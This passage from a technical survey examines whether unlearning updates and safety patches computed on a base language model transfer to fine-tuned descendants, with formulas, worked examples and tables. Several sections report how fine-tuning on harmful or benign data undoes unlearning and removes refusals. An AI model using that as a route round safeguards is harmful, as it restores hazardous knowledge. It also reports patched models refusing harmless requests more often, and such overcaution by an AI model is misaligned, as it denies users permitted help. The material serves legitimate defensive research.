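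Their remedy is to use all the vectors from the search instead of choosing one. They keep an entry only if it has the same sign in every vector, average the kept entries across the vectors, and set the rest to zero. Suppose three runs give (0.03, −0.01, 0.02), (0.05, 0.02, 0.01) and (0.04, −0.03, 0.03). The second entry changes sign between runs, so the merged vector is (0.04, 0, 0.02), and the provider subtracts a multiple of it. They reason that every run trains on the same forget set, so changes with the same sign in every run probably come from the data, while changes that differ in sign probably come from the settings.

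A separate test on the car dataset supported this reasoning. Subtracting only the entries with conflicting signs left the smallest CLIP model with 40.2% accuracy, while subtracting only the consistent entries left it with 27.4% and subtracting the plain average left it with 31.7%. The improvement was smaller across all eight datasets, where accuracy averaged 20.8% after NegMerge and 23.6% after subtracting the best single vector. The vector merged from 30 runs changed fewer than 10% of the weights.

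Kim and colleagues also made a small image classifier forget a random tenth of its training images and compared the edited models with one retrained without those images. The average difference from the retrained model across three accuracy scores and a membership inference test was 1.07 points for NegMerge and 1.62 for the best single vector. On the forgotten images, however, the single-vector model was closer to the retrained one. It classified 94.9% of them correctly, compared with 94.8% for the retrained model and 96.6% for the NegMerge model.

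Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Task Simplex Arithmetic*, also found that task vectors are sensitive to fine-tuning settings, and that unlearning was less effective when the resulting models' predictions varied more. Their method treats the available vectors as the corners of a simplex, which is a line segment for two vectors and a triangle for three. Every point inside is a weighted average of the corners and defines a slightly different edited model. The researchers derived a formula for the combined prediction of infinitely many such models, so they don't have to build each one. A provider may not be able to publish the result as an update, because the formula combines predictions and transfer requires a single list of weight changes.

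Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, argue that negated vectors have a more basic problem. Training on the forget set also changes features that the retained data needs, and subtracting the whole vector damages those features too. Their method starts from the change $\tau_m$ that training on all the data produced, and separates out the part that belongs to the forget set. For each layer, they collect the activations that the forget and retain examples produce and find a few dominant directions in each group. They then look for a forget component $\tau_F$ that minimises

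$$\lVert (\tau_m - \tau_F)P_F \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \tau_F P_R \rVert^2 + \gamma \lVert \tau_F \rVert^2,$$

where $P_F$ and $P_R$ pick out the forget and retain directions. The three terms penalise forget information left in the model, damage along retain directions, and a large edit. The final step subtracts $\alpha\tau_F$ from the weights.

In the exact solution, a direction whose overlap with the retain set is $\sigma$, from 0 to 1, keeps a fraction $1/(1+\gamma+\lambda\sigma^2)$ of its original change. With $\lambda = 4$ and $\gamma = 0$, a direction specific to the forget set ($\sigma = 0$) keeps all of its change, while one shared completely by both sets ($\sigma = 1$) keeps a fifth.

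The comparison below comes from their experiment on an image classifier that had to forget ten classes of dogs and cats. Test accuracy is measured on new images, and the Unmerge row shows the best of three variants.

| Model | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the classes | 0.0 | 100.0 | 74.5 |
| Negated task vector | 0.3 | 89.7 | 62.6 |
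| NegMerge | 0.9 | 91.6 | 64.3 |
| Unmerge | 0.0 | 99.9 | 73.6 |

All three edits removed the classes, but both kinds of negated vector lowered test accuracy by at least ten points. There is much less evidence for language models. In a preliminary TOFU experiment on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Unmerge reached a forget quality of 0.13 and a utility of 0.630, while RMU, the activation-based method of Li and colleagues, reached 0.09 and 0.633.

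Unmerge removes what the forget examples have in common, which can be more than the request covers. When Tang and colleagues used it to forget half the images of each of several tree species, accuracy on the other half fell just as much. When they chose the images to forget at random, the method did almost nothing. It may be better suited to removing everything about a person than to removing particular documents.

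Ilharco, Kim, Tang and their colleagues subtracted each vector from the model it was made for, so their results measure how well an update can work on its own model, not whether it transfers. The sensitivity to settings still matters for transfer, because the provider would choose them by testing on the base, and the best vector for the base may not be the best for a descendant.

### Choosing the coefficient for a descendant

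The provider can recommend a value for $\alpha$, but each holder has a reason to check it. In the linear example, the heavily fine-tuned descendant should have moved by (0.1, 1) when the base moved by (1, 1). No single $\alpha$ produces both changes, and the value with the smallest squared error, 0.55, moves the first weight too far and the second not far enough.

A holder can adapt the 95% rule by replacing ImageNet with validation data from their own task and choosing the largest $\alpha$ that keeps performance above a set level. This needs no access to the forget set, but it can't show that the descendant has forgotten anything, and the chosen $\alpha$ may be well beyond what the retrain standard requires. Tang and colleagues report that accuracy on the forget set is usually enough to choose $\alpha$ for their method, but a hospital that received only the update could not measure that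 accuracy.

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a text model, on four language tasks, then tried adding task vectors from 427 compatible models on the Hub. With the best vector and coefficient for each task, the average score rose from 78.1 to 78.6. As in transfer, each vector was computed from the shared base and added to a model with its own fine-tuning. But these vectors added skills instead of removing them, and the gain from the best of 427 is weak evidence of how a typical vector would perform.

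They also added pairs of task vectors to the base, and the combined models kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of separately fine-tuned models on image tasks and 96.7% on language tasks. They scaled both vectors by the same coefficient, so they could reduce conflicts by weakening both. Transfer keeps $\tau$ at full strength and scales only $u$, because the holder doesn't want to weaken their own fine-tune.

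### What has to match

Adding the update to a descendant works only if each of the descendant's weights still has the same role as the weight in that position in the base model, which a shared architecture does not guarantee. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, trace the problem to the order of a network's units. If someone reorders the units in a hidden layer and rearranges the connecting weights to match, the network computes the same function. A network with two hidden layers of three units each has 36 equivalent orderings, and real models have far more. Two models trained separately will almost certainly use different orderings, so adding $u$ from one to the other would change the wrong units.

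Fine-tuning normally avoids this problem because it starts with the units already in their roles and changes them only slightly. A conversion tool can reintroduce the problem by reordering units or joining several tensors into one. The holder then has to reverse the conversion before adding $u$. A later section covers descendants for which no simple reversal exists.

The holder also needs the exact revision of the base model that the provider unlearned. Suppose the provider released version 1.0, raised the first weight by 0.10 in version 1.1, and then unlearned from 1.1. The true update is (−0.02, 0, 0.05). A holder who subtracts version 1.0 from the unlearned model gets (0.08, 0, 0.05), which moves the first weight in the wrong direction. The error would be much larger if the provider had unlearned a chat model and the holder subtracted the raw pretrained model, because the difference would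 include all of the chat training. The provider could prevent this by publishing $u$ itself or a checksum of the correct base files.

A descendant of version 1.0 can still receive the correct $u$. The difference between the versions then acts as part of that descendant's $\tau$, and the update may fit less well.

Holders sometimes add parts that the base never had. Ilharco and colleagues suggest that when fine-tuning introduces new parameters, such as an output layer for a classification task, one could combine only the shared weights, but they did not test this. The same approach would let a holder transfer an update to a model with an enlarged vocabulary. A language model stores one row of weights for each token, a word or piece of a word. If the base has 32,000 tokens and the hospital added eight medical terms at the end, it can append eight rows of zeros to the corresponding part of $u$,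 so that adding $u$ leaves the rows for the new terms unchanged. If the hospital reordered the vocabulary, it has to match rows by token instead of by position.

Inserting new layers shifts the number of every later layer, so the holder must match layers to the base model's by origin. A newly trained layer gets no update. If the holder enlarged the model by duplicating an existing layer, the duplicate began with the same weights as the original, but it is unclear whether it should receive the same part of $u$.

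### Doses in merged models

Once some copies have received the update, people will merge them with others, and the result may contain more or less of $u$ than intended. It helps to count in doses, where one dose is one full copy of $u$. When someone averages a patched copy with an unpatched one,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1 + u) + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1 + \theta_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}u,$$

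the merged model has half a dose. Its holder must add another $\tfrac{1}{2}u$ to reach a full one, and adding the whole update would bring it to one and a half. In an average of four copies, three of them patched, the dose is 0.75 and the missing amount is 0.25.

Task arithmetic merges work differently because their coefficients need not add up to one. The person merging takes each copy's difference from the base, multiplies it by a coefficient $\lambda_i$ and adds the results to the base. If copy $i$ already contains $d_i$ doses, the merged model is

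$$\theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i(\tau_i + d_i u),$$

which contains $\sum_i \lambda_i d_i$ doses. Three patched copies with a coefficient of 0.4 each therefore give 1.2 doses, and the holder would have to subtract $0.2u$ to return to one. Ilharco and colleagues found that coefficients between 0.3 and 0.5 often came close to the best result, so overdoses could be common when people merge many patched copies. Eight of them at 0.3 would give 2.4 doses.

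The dose also depends on which base the person uses. If they start from the unlearned base and take all the differences from it, the differences of patched copies no longer contain $u$, while those of unpatched copies contain $-u$. For three copies at 0.4 each, the doses are:

| Patched copies | Starting from the original base | Starting from the unlearned base |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
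| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

The unlearned base is the better choice when every copy has the update, because the merged model then includes the update exactly once, whatever the coefficients are. With three unpatched copies, however, merging from the unlearned base moves the weights past the original base, in the direction opposite to the update, and could make the unwanted knowledge stronger than it was before unlearning.

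This calculation doesn't work for merging methods that do more than add and scale. TIES-Merging, for example, discards small entries and chooses a sign for each remaining one based on its signs across the copies. Several patched copies would all push that choice toward the sign of the same $u$, so the merged model might keep the full update in some weights and none of it in others. No single rescaling of $u$ could then correct the result. If unpatched versions of all the copies are still available, it is simpler to merge those and then add $u$ once.

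Each application adds the update to the weights again, so someone who downloads a copy needs to know whether an earlier holder has already applied it. Even a correct count gives only the total change in the weights, not how much the model has forgotten. A neural network responds nonlinearly, so adding half the update may cause much more or much less than half the forgetting.

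## Does the transferred update work in experiments?

McKinney and colleagues came closest to testing transfer on a language model. They made Zephyr-7B forget hazardous biology, fine-tuned it until most of the knowledge came back, and found that adding the unlearning update to the fine-tuned model suppressed some of that knowledge again. Three other groups have tested a related operation on many more descendants, using patches that restore a model's refusals of harmful requests.

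### How K-FADE computes the update

McKinney and colleagues' unlearning method, K-FADE, takes a few large steps. Before each one, it estimates how much changes in the weights would affect the model's behaviour on thousands of retain passages. Gradient difference takes small steps and checks each against only a small batch of retain data.

For a small weight change $\delta$, the model's output probabilities on the retain set shift by approximately

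$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\,\delta,$$

where the shift is a KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and $G$ is a curvature matrix fitted on the retain set. High curvature in some direction means that a small move in that direction changes the retained behaviour a lot. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the forget set, one step is

$$r = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} g, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{r}{\sqrt{g^\top r}}.$$

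Multiplying by the inverse of $G$ shrinks the step in directions where the retain set is sensitive and leaves it large elsewhere. The small constant $\lambda$ prevents very large steps in directions where the curvature is close to zero. The square root scales each step so that the predicted disturbance to the retain set is about the same regardless of the gradient's size.

In a model with two weights, curvatures of 100 and 1, and a forget gradient of (1, 1), K-FADE moves the weights by (0.01, 1), ignoring $\lambda$ and the scaling. The predicted disturbance is about 0.5. A plain gradient step that raised the forget loss by the same amount would move the weights by (0.505, 0.505), with a predicted disturbance of about 12.9. K-FADE achieves the same forgetting with about a twenty-fifth of the predicted disturbance because it mostly changes the weight that has little effect on the retain set.

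The exact $G$ is far too large to store, with about 3 × 10¹⁵ entries for a single 4,000 by 14,000 weight matrix. K-FADE replaces it with two smaller matrices, one for the inputs to the weight matrix and one for the gradients at its outputs, which together have about 212 million entries. This approximation treats the inputs and gradients as independent and ignores interactions between weight matrices. It still worked much better on TOFU than a cruder version that treats every weight separately. Fitting the more accurate variant took about as long as retraining on the TOFU data, but a provider can store the result and reuse it for later deletions.

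For hazardous knowledge, McKinney and colleagues also replaced the usual loss, which has almost no gradient where a model is very confident, including on the text it has memorised best. They used a margin loss, which compares the score of the correct next word with the scores of all the others and keeps a useful gradient in those cases.

The protection applies to the base model's weights and the provider's retain set. Suppose fine-tuning made a hospital's task depend heavily on the second weight in the example, raising the curvature there to 100. The same step of (0.01, 1) would then have a predicted disturbance of about 50 on that task, and the provider could not detect this from its own calculation.

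There is also reason to expect K-FADE updates to transfer well to descendants whose fine-tuning data resembles the retain set. In the earlier linear example, transfer was exact when the update left the model's predictions on the holder's fine-tuning inputs unchanged, and K-FADE is designed to leave predictions on the retain set unchanged. McKinney and colleagues did not test this inference from the linear case.

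### What the update did to the base model

The researchers took four steps to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B and four more to remove knowledge useful for cyberattacks. Each step used 2,500 forget passages. The retain set was 4,000 passages from Wikipedia, plus 4,000 harmless passages about computer security for the last four steps.

They compared K-FADE with RMU, the activation-based method from the WMDP paper, and ELM, which trains the model to steer away from the unwanted knowledge while giving fluent, harmless answers. MT-Bench tests conversational fluency, and GPT-4 scores the answers out of 10. The last column is the average KL divergence from the original model's answers to 30,000 ordinary instructions.

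| Model | Hazardous biology (%) | Hazardous security (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench | Change in ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3 | 44.7 | 58.4 | 7.2 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8 | 27.3 | 56.7 | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4 | 27.1 | 57.5 | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1 | 27.7 | 57.2 | 6.91 | 0.029 |

All three methods brought scores on hazardous knowledge close to chance and had similar effects on MMLU. K-FADE changed ordinary answers the least on average.

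Some severe failures don't show up in the averages. When McKinney and colleagues asked the K-FADE model how a virus enters a host cell, it produced a string of repeated word fragments and brackets. The RMU model produced similar gibberish when asked to summarise a passage about smallpox, and the ELM model gave nonsensical answers about simple computer programs. A general chatbot might rarely encounter such questions, but a hospital's chatbot would get many about viruses. The holder's model could therefore fail at part of its main task even if the update had exactly the same effect as on the base model.

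### The transfer test

For the transfer test, the researchers fine-tuned the models unlearned with K-FADE, RMU and ELM, and the original model as a control. They trained each model separately on three datasets: ordinary Wikipedia text, harmless papers on biology and virology, and a small part of the forget set. Each run adjusted all the weights for 200 steps with a batch size of 8 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, so it used at most 1,600 different examples.

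Fine-tuning undid most of the unlearning. K-FADE retained the most unlearning when the new data was Wikipedia text, but not when it was biology papers. Adding each method's update to the fine-tuned models then lowered their accuracy on hazardous biology again, even for models that had just trained on part of the forget set. K-FADE's update restored the most forgetting, and McKinney and colleagues say it transferred significantly better than the updates from RMU and ELM.

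They plot the accuracies after transfer in a bar chart, but their text describes the effect only in general terms, saying that transfer recovers some of the unlearning. They offer no tested explanation for K-FADE's advantage.

Unlike the hospital's copy, the models in the chart had already contained the update before their fine-tuning. Such a model has weights $\theta_{\text{base}} + u + \tau'$, where $\tau'$ is the change from fine-tuning the unlearned model. Adding the update again gives

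$$\theta_{\text{base}} + 2u + \tau',$$

which contains two doses, although $\tau'$ may have cancelled part of the first.

Adding $u$ a second time could make transfer look more effective than it would be for the hospital, which would add it only once. But it could also make transfer look less effective. Fine-tuning had restored the hazardous knowledge in these models while $u$ was already in the weights, perhaps by bypassing the changes $u$ had made. Adding $u$ again might then have less effect than adding it to a model that had never contained it. The result is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much an ordinary descendant would forget.

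A cleaner test would add the update once to the fine-tuned control models, which had never undergone unlearning. This test would need no new training because McKinney and colleagues had already made those models.

Even a clean result would cover only one model and one subject. The fine-tuning was also light. The optimiser changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so 200 steps could move a weight by only about 0.002. Many real descendants are trained for much longer. One of the three datasets, Wikipedia text, came from the same collection as the retain set, which may have made it an especially easy case for K-FADE.

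The chart shows accuracy only on the hazardous biology questions, so it can't show whether the fine-tuned model kept its new skills after the update, which a holder of that model would also want to know. These accuracies also measure suppression rather than similarity to a retrained model. K-FADE's TOFU scores do compare it with retraining, but they don't involve transfer. McKinney and colleagues give no formal guarantee for either setting.

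They intended transfer for a company that fine-tunes models for its customers and keeps the weights. After each customer's training run, the company could add the stored update before giving the customer access. Anyone with their own copy of the weights can also add the update, so a cooperative hospital doesn't need the company to keep them. But a holder who wants the unlearned knowledge back can fine-tune the patched model again. The next section covers this relearning.

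### Safety patches on many descendants

Chatbots normally learn during training to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack. Further fine-tuning can weaken those refusals, even when the new data is harmless. To counter this, researchers compute a safety patch once for a base model and add it to the model's fine-tunes. The arithmetic is the same as for transferring an unlearning update, but the patch strengthens a behaviour instead of removing information.

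The widest test is by Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*. They show the base model harmful and harmless prompts, record its internal activations at the end of each prompt, and subtract the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. In the version they emphasise, each layer gets its own direction $v$, scaled to length one. The change to a weight matrix $W$ is

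$$\Delta W = \lambda\, v\,(v^\top W).$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, this makes the part of the base model matrix's output along $v$ 20% larger, so 5 becomes 6, and leaves the rest of the output unchanged. The stored patch is computed from the base model and stays fixed, so in a descendant it adds 20% of what the base model's matrix would have produced along $v$, regardless of what the descendant's own matrix produces.

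Han and Takahashi applied one patch per base model to fine-tunes that other people had published on the Hub, which makes their sample more realistic than one trained in the laboratory. The sample includes eight models from the Llama-3.2-1B family, four from Qwen3-1.7B, and four from each of two larger families. One of the Llama models is the raw pretrained model from which the chat version came, so it is not strictly a descendant. The scores below show the change in percentage points after the patch, and higher is better in every column. A negative number under "harmless requests" means the models refused more of them.

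| Base model | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing cyberattack help | Answering harmless requests | General knowledge and reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

Models in every family refused harmful requests more often, but they also refused harmless ones more often. For the largest models, the losses slightly outweighed the gains. None of the four scores measures what each model was fine-tuned for, so the table would not show whether a coding model had become worse at coding.

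The results varied widely between models. One Llama fine-tune gained 6.5 points on average across the four scores, while three others lost between 1.1 and 2.0. Neither the size of the weight changes nor the similarity between a fine-tune's internal refusal direction and its base model's reliably predicted which models would benefit. The Llama fine-tune that gained 6.5 points had a refusal direction very different from its base model's, while a Qwen fine-tune whose direction was nearly identical to its base model's gained only 0.1.

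Some of the variation came from how the researchers made the patch. For one of the three models that got worse, replacing the harmless prompts used to compute $v$ with ordinary instructions turned a loss of 1.8 points into a gain of 0.5. So when a patch gives a bad result on one descendant, a better patch may still work.

These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scoring. Three language models judged the answers, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. Scoring with only one judge sometimes turned a safety gain into a loss. The test prompts also came from the same benchmarks as the prompts used to compute the patch.

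Han and Takahashi also tested RESTA, an older method that is arithmetically closer to an unlearning update. RESTA trains the base model to behave unsafely, subtracts the resulting weights from the original ones, and adds part of the difference to each fine-tune. The difference is a negated task vector, like those Ilharco and colleagues used for forgetting, but RESTA adds it to models other than the one it came from. On the same eight Llama models, adding half of the difference improved refusals of harmful requests by 5.9 points and lowered general ability by 0.5 points. The models also refused slightly fewer harmless requests.

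### Training a patch to survive fine-tuning

Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *TRACE* that RESTA was much less successful against fine-tuning on harmful data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of harmful examples and measured how often its answers to new harmful requests were safe. RESTA raised the safe share to 99% for one model but left the other two at 15% and 8%. Increasing RESTA's strength raised the safe share for one of those two from 10.5% to 74.4%, but at the same strength, a harmless model fine-tuned to summarise conversations fell from 50.4% to 6.3% on its own task.

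TRACE, their alternative, trains the patch on simulated descendants. The provider alternates between two operations:

1. Fine-tune the base model on one batch of harmful examples and one batch of ordinary tasks, with the patch switched off.
2. Freeze the resulting model, switch the patch on, and train only the patch, so that the combined model refuses harmful requests and still does the ordinary tasks.

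The underlying model drifts a little further from the base model in every round, so the patch has to work at many distances from the base. The finished patch is a low-rank adapter, which the provider adds to each fine-tune at full strength and without adjustment.

Li and colleagues made one TRACE patch for Llama-3.1-8B and one for Qwen3.5-9B, and tested each on nine fine-tunes of its base model. In each set, three were trained on harmful data, three on ordinary tasks (summarising conversations, writing database queries and solving mathematics problems), and three on a mixture. The six models trained only on harmful data gave safe answers between 2% and 18% of the time without a patch, and 100% of the time with one. For the models trained on a mixture, the rate of safe answers rose from 1–20% to at least 94%. The patches changed accuracy on the ordinary tasks by no more than 1.7 percentage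 points.

The patch also remained effective after longer training. After 30 passes through the harmful data instead of the usual five, the lowest safe share was 98.7%. This is better evidence about heavily fine-tuned descendants than the 200-step K-FADE test, although it concerns refusals. The researchers trained all the descendants themselves, using the same basic procedure they had simulated. They leave finer judgments about borderline requests to later work, so their results provide little evidence about the unnecessary refusals Han and Takahashi found.

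A provider might adapt this approach to unlearning by simulating some likely fine-tuning and training one update to suppress the forget set throughout that fine-tuning. The retain loss would then protect a range of possible descendants as well as the base. A single update would still not solve the problem from the linear example, where descendants with different fine-tuning histories needed different changes to meet the retrain standard.

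### How much a fixed patch can do

Holders could instead adjust the patch for each model. *SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) compares this option with adding the patch unchanged. It starts with a safe model and a deliberately weakened copy, and trains an adapter that makes the copy behave like the safe model. It keeps only the layers that respond more strongly to harmful text than to harmless text. For each descendant, it freezes the adapter and uses a few examples to tune one coefficient per remaining layer.

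The SafeGene paper tested adapters for five base models, each on four fine-tunes that had learned tasks such as classifying news stories or answering yes-or-no questions. Training for each task used 9,000 examples. On average, fine-tuning raised the share of harmful prompts that produced a harmful answer from 32.2% to 39.9%, and SafeGene reduced it to 28.4%. Average task accuracy barely changed, from 90.06% before SafeGene to 90.12% after.

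All 20 descendants became safer, but by very different amounts. The share of harmful answers fell by 26.0 points for a small Qwen model trained on news stories, and by only 2.8 points for a Llama model trained on yes-or-no questions. Much of the difference was between base models. The average fall was 21.5 points for the four descendants of Qwen2.5-1.5B and 4.4 points for those of Llama-3-8B. Each base model had its own new adapter, made by the same procedure.

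For Qwen2.5-7B, Wang and colleagues also tested the patch with every coefficient left at 1, which is the closest they came to plain transfer. On one benchmark, this reduced the average share of harmful answers from 49.6% to 36.0%, and tuning the coefficients reduced it to 34.6%, so most of the benefit came from the fixed patch. Tuning also improved accuracy on all four tasks, by between 0.06 and 0.92 points. Holders of these four models would have lost little by skipping the tuning, but the test covers only one base model.

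### Why refusals are easier to restore than data is to remove

The safety results show that a fixed weight change can have its intended effect on many fine-tunes of the same base model. An unlearning update would probably work less well than these results suggest, because safety is a simpler target than unlearning.

A refusal is a general response to many different requests. The model has to recognise that a request is harmful and start its answer differently, but it doesn't need to lose the information it withholds. Li and colleagues found that a low-rank patch was enough even after fine-tuning had changed all the weights, and they suggest that a few directions control refusals. Information about a person may be more widely distributed. A model may be able to use it when asked for the person's employer, completing a sentence about their home town, or translating a text that mentions them.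 An update that prevents this in one of these tasks may not prevent it in the others.

The base model is also a good model for a safety patch to copy, because it already refuses harmful requests. Many descendants probably retain part of that ability, and the patch only has to strengthen it. A provider removing data from a large language model has no similar model to copy unless it can afford to retrain the base. The hospital's fine-tuning has also probably left most of the unwanted information in place, so the update has to remove information the model can still use.

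The standard of success is also less strict for safety than for unlearning. SafeGene's patched models gave fewer harmful answers on average than the original base models did, which is an improvement for safety. Under the retrain standard, overshooting is an error. A descendant that avoids every sentence containing a person's name would behave differently from one that had never encountered that person, and the difference could reveal that somebody had asked for a deletion. McKinney and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their models, which became noticeably less fluent on the forget set, unlike a retrained model.

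In one respect, however, the safety experiments were harder than the opening case. Li, He and their colleagues added the patch to models that had trained directly on harmful answers, so the fine-tuning had worked against the behaviour the patch was meant to restore. A hospital that trains on medical conversations has no reason to teach its model more about the person in the Wikipedia article. If its data never mentions them, $\tau$ may counteract the unlearning update less directly than the harmful fine-tuning counteracted the safety patches.

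## How does the descendant's own fine-tuning interfere?

The hospital's fine-tuning can change what the update does, even if the hospital's data never mentions the person in the Wikipedia article. A network's weights act together, so changing one weight can alter the effect of changing another. Interference is the difference between the combined effect of $u$ and $\tau$ and the sum of their separate effects.

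### The cross term

Close to the base model, a quadratic function approximates any smooth loss. For a small weight change $\delta$,

$$L(\theta_{\text{base}} + \delta) \approx L(\theta_{\text{base}}) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta .$$

The gradient $g$ holds the slope of the loss for each weight, and the curvature matrix $H$ records how changing one weight alters the slopes of all of them. A patched descendant has $\delta = \tau + u$, which gives a total change in the loss of

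$$\left(g^\top\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau^\top H\tau\right) + \left(g^\top u + \tfrac{1}{2}u^\top Hu\right) + \tau^\top H u .$$

The first bracket is the effect of fine-tuning alone, and the second is the effect of the update alone. The cross term, $\tau^\top H u$, is the interference. This decomposition comes from calculus, not from transfer experiments, and it holds for any loss as long as both changes are small.

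The update is supposed to raise the loss on the forget set, so a negative cross term means the descendant forgets less than the base did, and a positive one means it forgets more. The loss on the holder's own task should stay low, so a positive cross term there means extra damage.

Take a model with two weights. The update changes only the first, $u = (0.2, 0)$, and fine-tuning changes only the second, $\tau = (0, -0.2)$. Let the two losses have these gradients and curvatures at the base:

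$$g_F = (1, 1),\quad H_F = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 5\\ 5 & 10\end{pmatrix}, \qquad g_T = (-1, 2),\quad H_T = \begin{pmatrix}10 & -5\\ -5 & 10\end{pmatrix},$$

where $F$ stands for the forget set and $T$ for the holder's task. The losses then change as follows.

| Change to the base | Forget loss | Task loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 0 | −0.20 |
| Update alone | +0.28 | 0 |
| Sum of the two | +0.28 | −0.20 |
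| Both together | +0.08 | 0 |
| Cross term | −0.20 | +0.20 |

On its own, fine-tuning improves the task and leaves the unwanted knowledge unchanged, and the update alone raises the forget loss without affecting the task. Applying both removes most of the forgetting and all of the new skill. If fine-tuning had moved the second weight in the opposite direction, the cross term on the forget loss would have been +0.20, and the update would have worked better than it does on the base model.

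$\tau$ and $u$ are at right angles here and have no weight in common, so neither the angle between them nor their overlap gives any warning. A holder can measure interference without knowing $H$, by computing the loss of four models:

$$L(\text{patched descendant}) - L(\text{descendant}) - L(\text{unlearned base}) + L(\text{base}).$$

Without the forget set, the hospital could do this only for its own task.

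When a descendant's training has converged, the slope of its task loss is zero ($g_T + H_T\tau = 0$), and the increase in task loss from adding $u$ simplifies to $\tfrac{1}{2}u^\top H_T u$. In the example this is half of 10 × 0.2², or 0.20. The damage then depends only on how sharply the task loss curves along $u$. K-FADE limits the same kind of quantity, but on the provider's retain set.

### When the two effects stay separate

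Interference would vanish if each change affected the model only on its own inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call this property weight disentanglement. Applied to transfer, their definition requires that the patched model's output on an input $x$ satisfy

$$f(x;\, \theta_{\text{base}} + \tau + u) = \begin{cases} f(x;\, \theta_{\text{base}} + \tau) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to the holder's task,}\\ f(x;\, \theta_{\text{base}} + u) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to the forget set,}\\ f(x;\, \theta_{\text{base}}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

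The hospital's chatbot would answer medical questions exactly as it did before the patch, and questions about the person exactly as the unlearned base model does. The full definition covers any number of task vectors over a range of coefficients. It also assumes that the inputs of different tasks don't overlap. That is doubtful for a medical chatbot and an update that removes knowledge of dangerous viruses.

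Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure interference between two task vectors by counting how often a prediction on one task changes when they add the other task's vector. For the smallest of the CLIP image models from the negation experiments, this error was low near the base model and rose once the coefficients scaling the two vectors both exceeded 1. Transfer keeps $\tau$ at full strength, so it has less room than merging to stay in the low-error region.

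Interference also grows with the number of vectors. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added eight task vectors to a single base model, the smallest model tested kept 76.5% of the accuracy of separately fine-tuned models, and the largest kept 88.8%. These vectors added skills, but a descendant that receives a series of deletion updates may face a similar problem.

Weight disentanglement comes from pretraining. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition experiment with the smallest model, starting from random weights. Fine-tuning on one task at a time still gave an average accuracy of 48.5%, but adding the eight vectors gave 5.5%, no better than the untrained network. They also found that larger models were more disentangled. Both results are mildly encouraging for transfer, since descendants of large language models start from well-trained weights. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight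 Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) investigates the cause and proves that a condition sufficient for disentanglement also makes a network's weight vectors perpendicular to one another. Its method, OrthoReg, therefore encourages perpendicular weight vectors during fine-tuning.

### Updates that interfere less

If a model's outputs changed linearly with its weights, the effects of $u$ and $\tau$ on those outputs would add. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues built such a model by replacing the network with its linear approximation at the base and fine-tuning that approximation. Subtracting a task vector then lowered the smallest model's accuracy on the target task to 10.9%, less than half of what remained with ordinary fine-tuning, for the same loss of general accuracy. But the edited model also has to run as a linear approximation, so this method doesn't help with copies already fine-tuned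 in the usual way.

Linearity also isn't sufficient. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, point out that a linear model's vector for one task can still change its outputs on another. To prevent this, a vector $\tau_t$ trained on task $t$ must satisfy

$$\tau_t^\top \nabla_\theta f(x;\, \theta_{\text{base}}) = 0$$

for every input $x$ from the other tasks. A provider can't check this condition directly because it doesn't have the holders' data.

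Their method, TaLoS, doesn't need the data because the same weights seem to matter little whatever the task. For each weight, they estimated how strongly small changes affect the model's predictions on one task. When they deleted the least sensitive tenth of the weights, accuracy held up on the other tasks as well. TaLoS therefore freezes the 90 to 99% of weights that are most sensitive and fine-tunes only the rest.

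Iurada and colleagues tested the resulting vectors by subtracting them from the base model. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, remaining on the target tasks under the 95% rule for control accuracy. The first two columns are CLIP models and the last two are versions of T5. For the TIES row, they applied TIES-Merging to the ordinary vector.

| Vector subtracted | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | T5-Small | T5-Large |
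|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 65.5 | 55.7 | 51.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.0 | 20.6 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| Ordinary, trimmed by TIES | 21.9 | 24.5 | 55.0 | 46.2 |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 11.2 | 10.9 | 44.5 | 41.4 |
| TaLoS | 11.0 | 10.7 | 39.6 | 37.2 |

TaLoS matched linearised fine-tuning on images and runs as a normal network. Its gains on language were much smaller, and it removed only about four more points than ordinary fine-tuning. TIES weakened forgetting in three of these four models and nearly eliminated it on T5-Small.

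All of these edit the base itself. TaLoS is attractive for transfer because the provider can apply it without anything from the holders. But it selects weights that are insensitive in the base, and a holder's fine-tuned model may depend on some of them.

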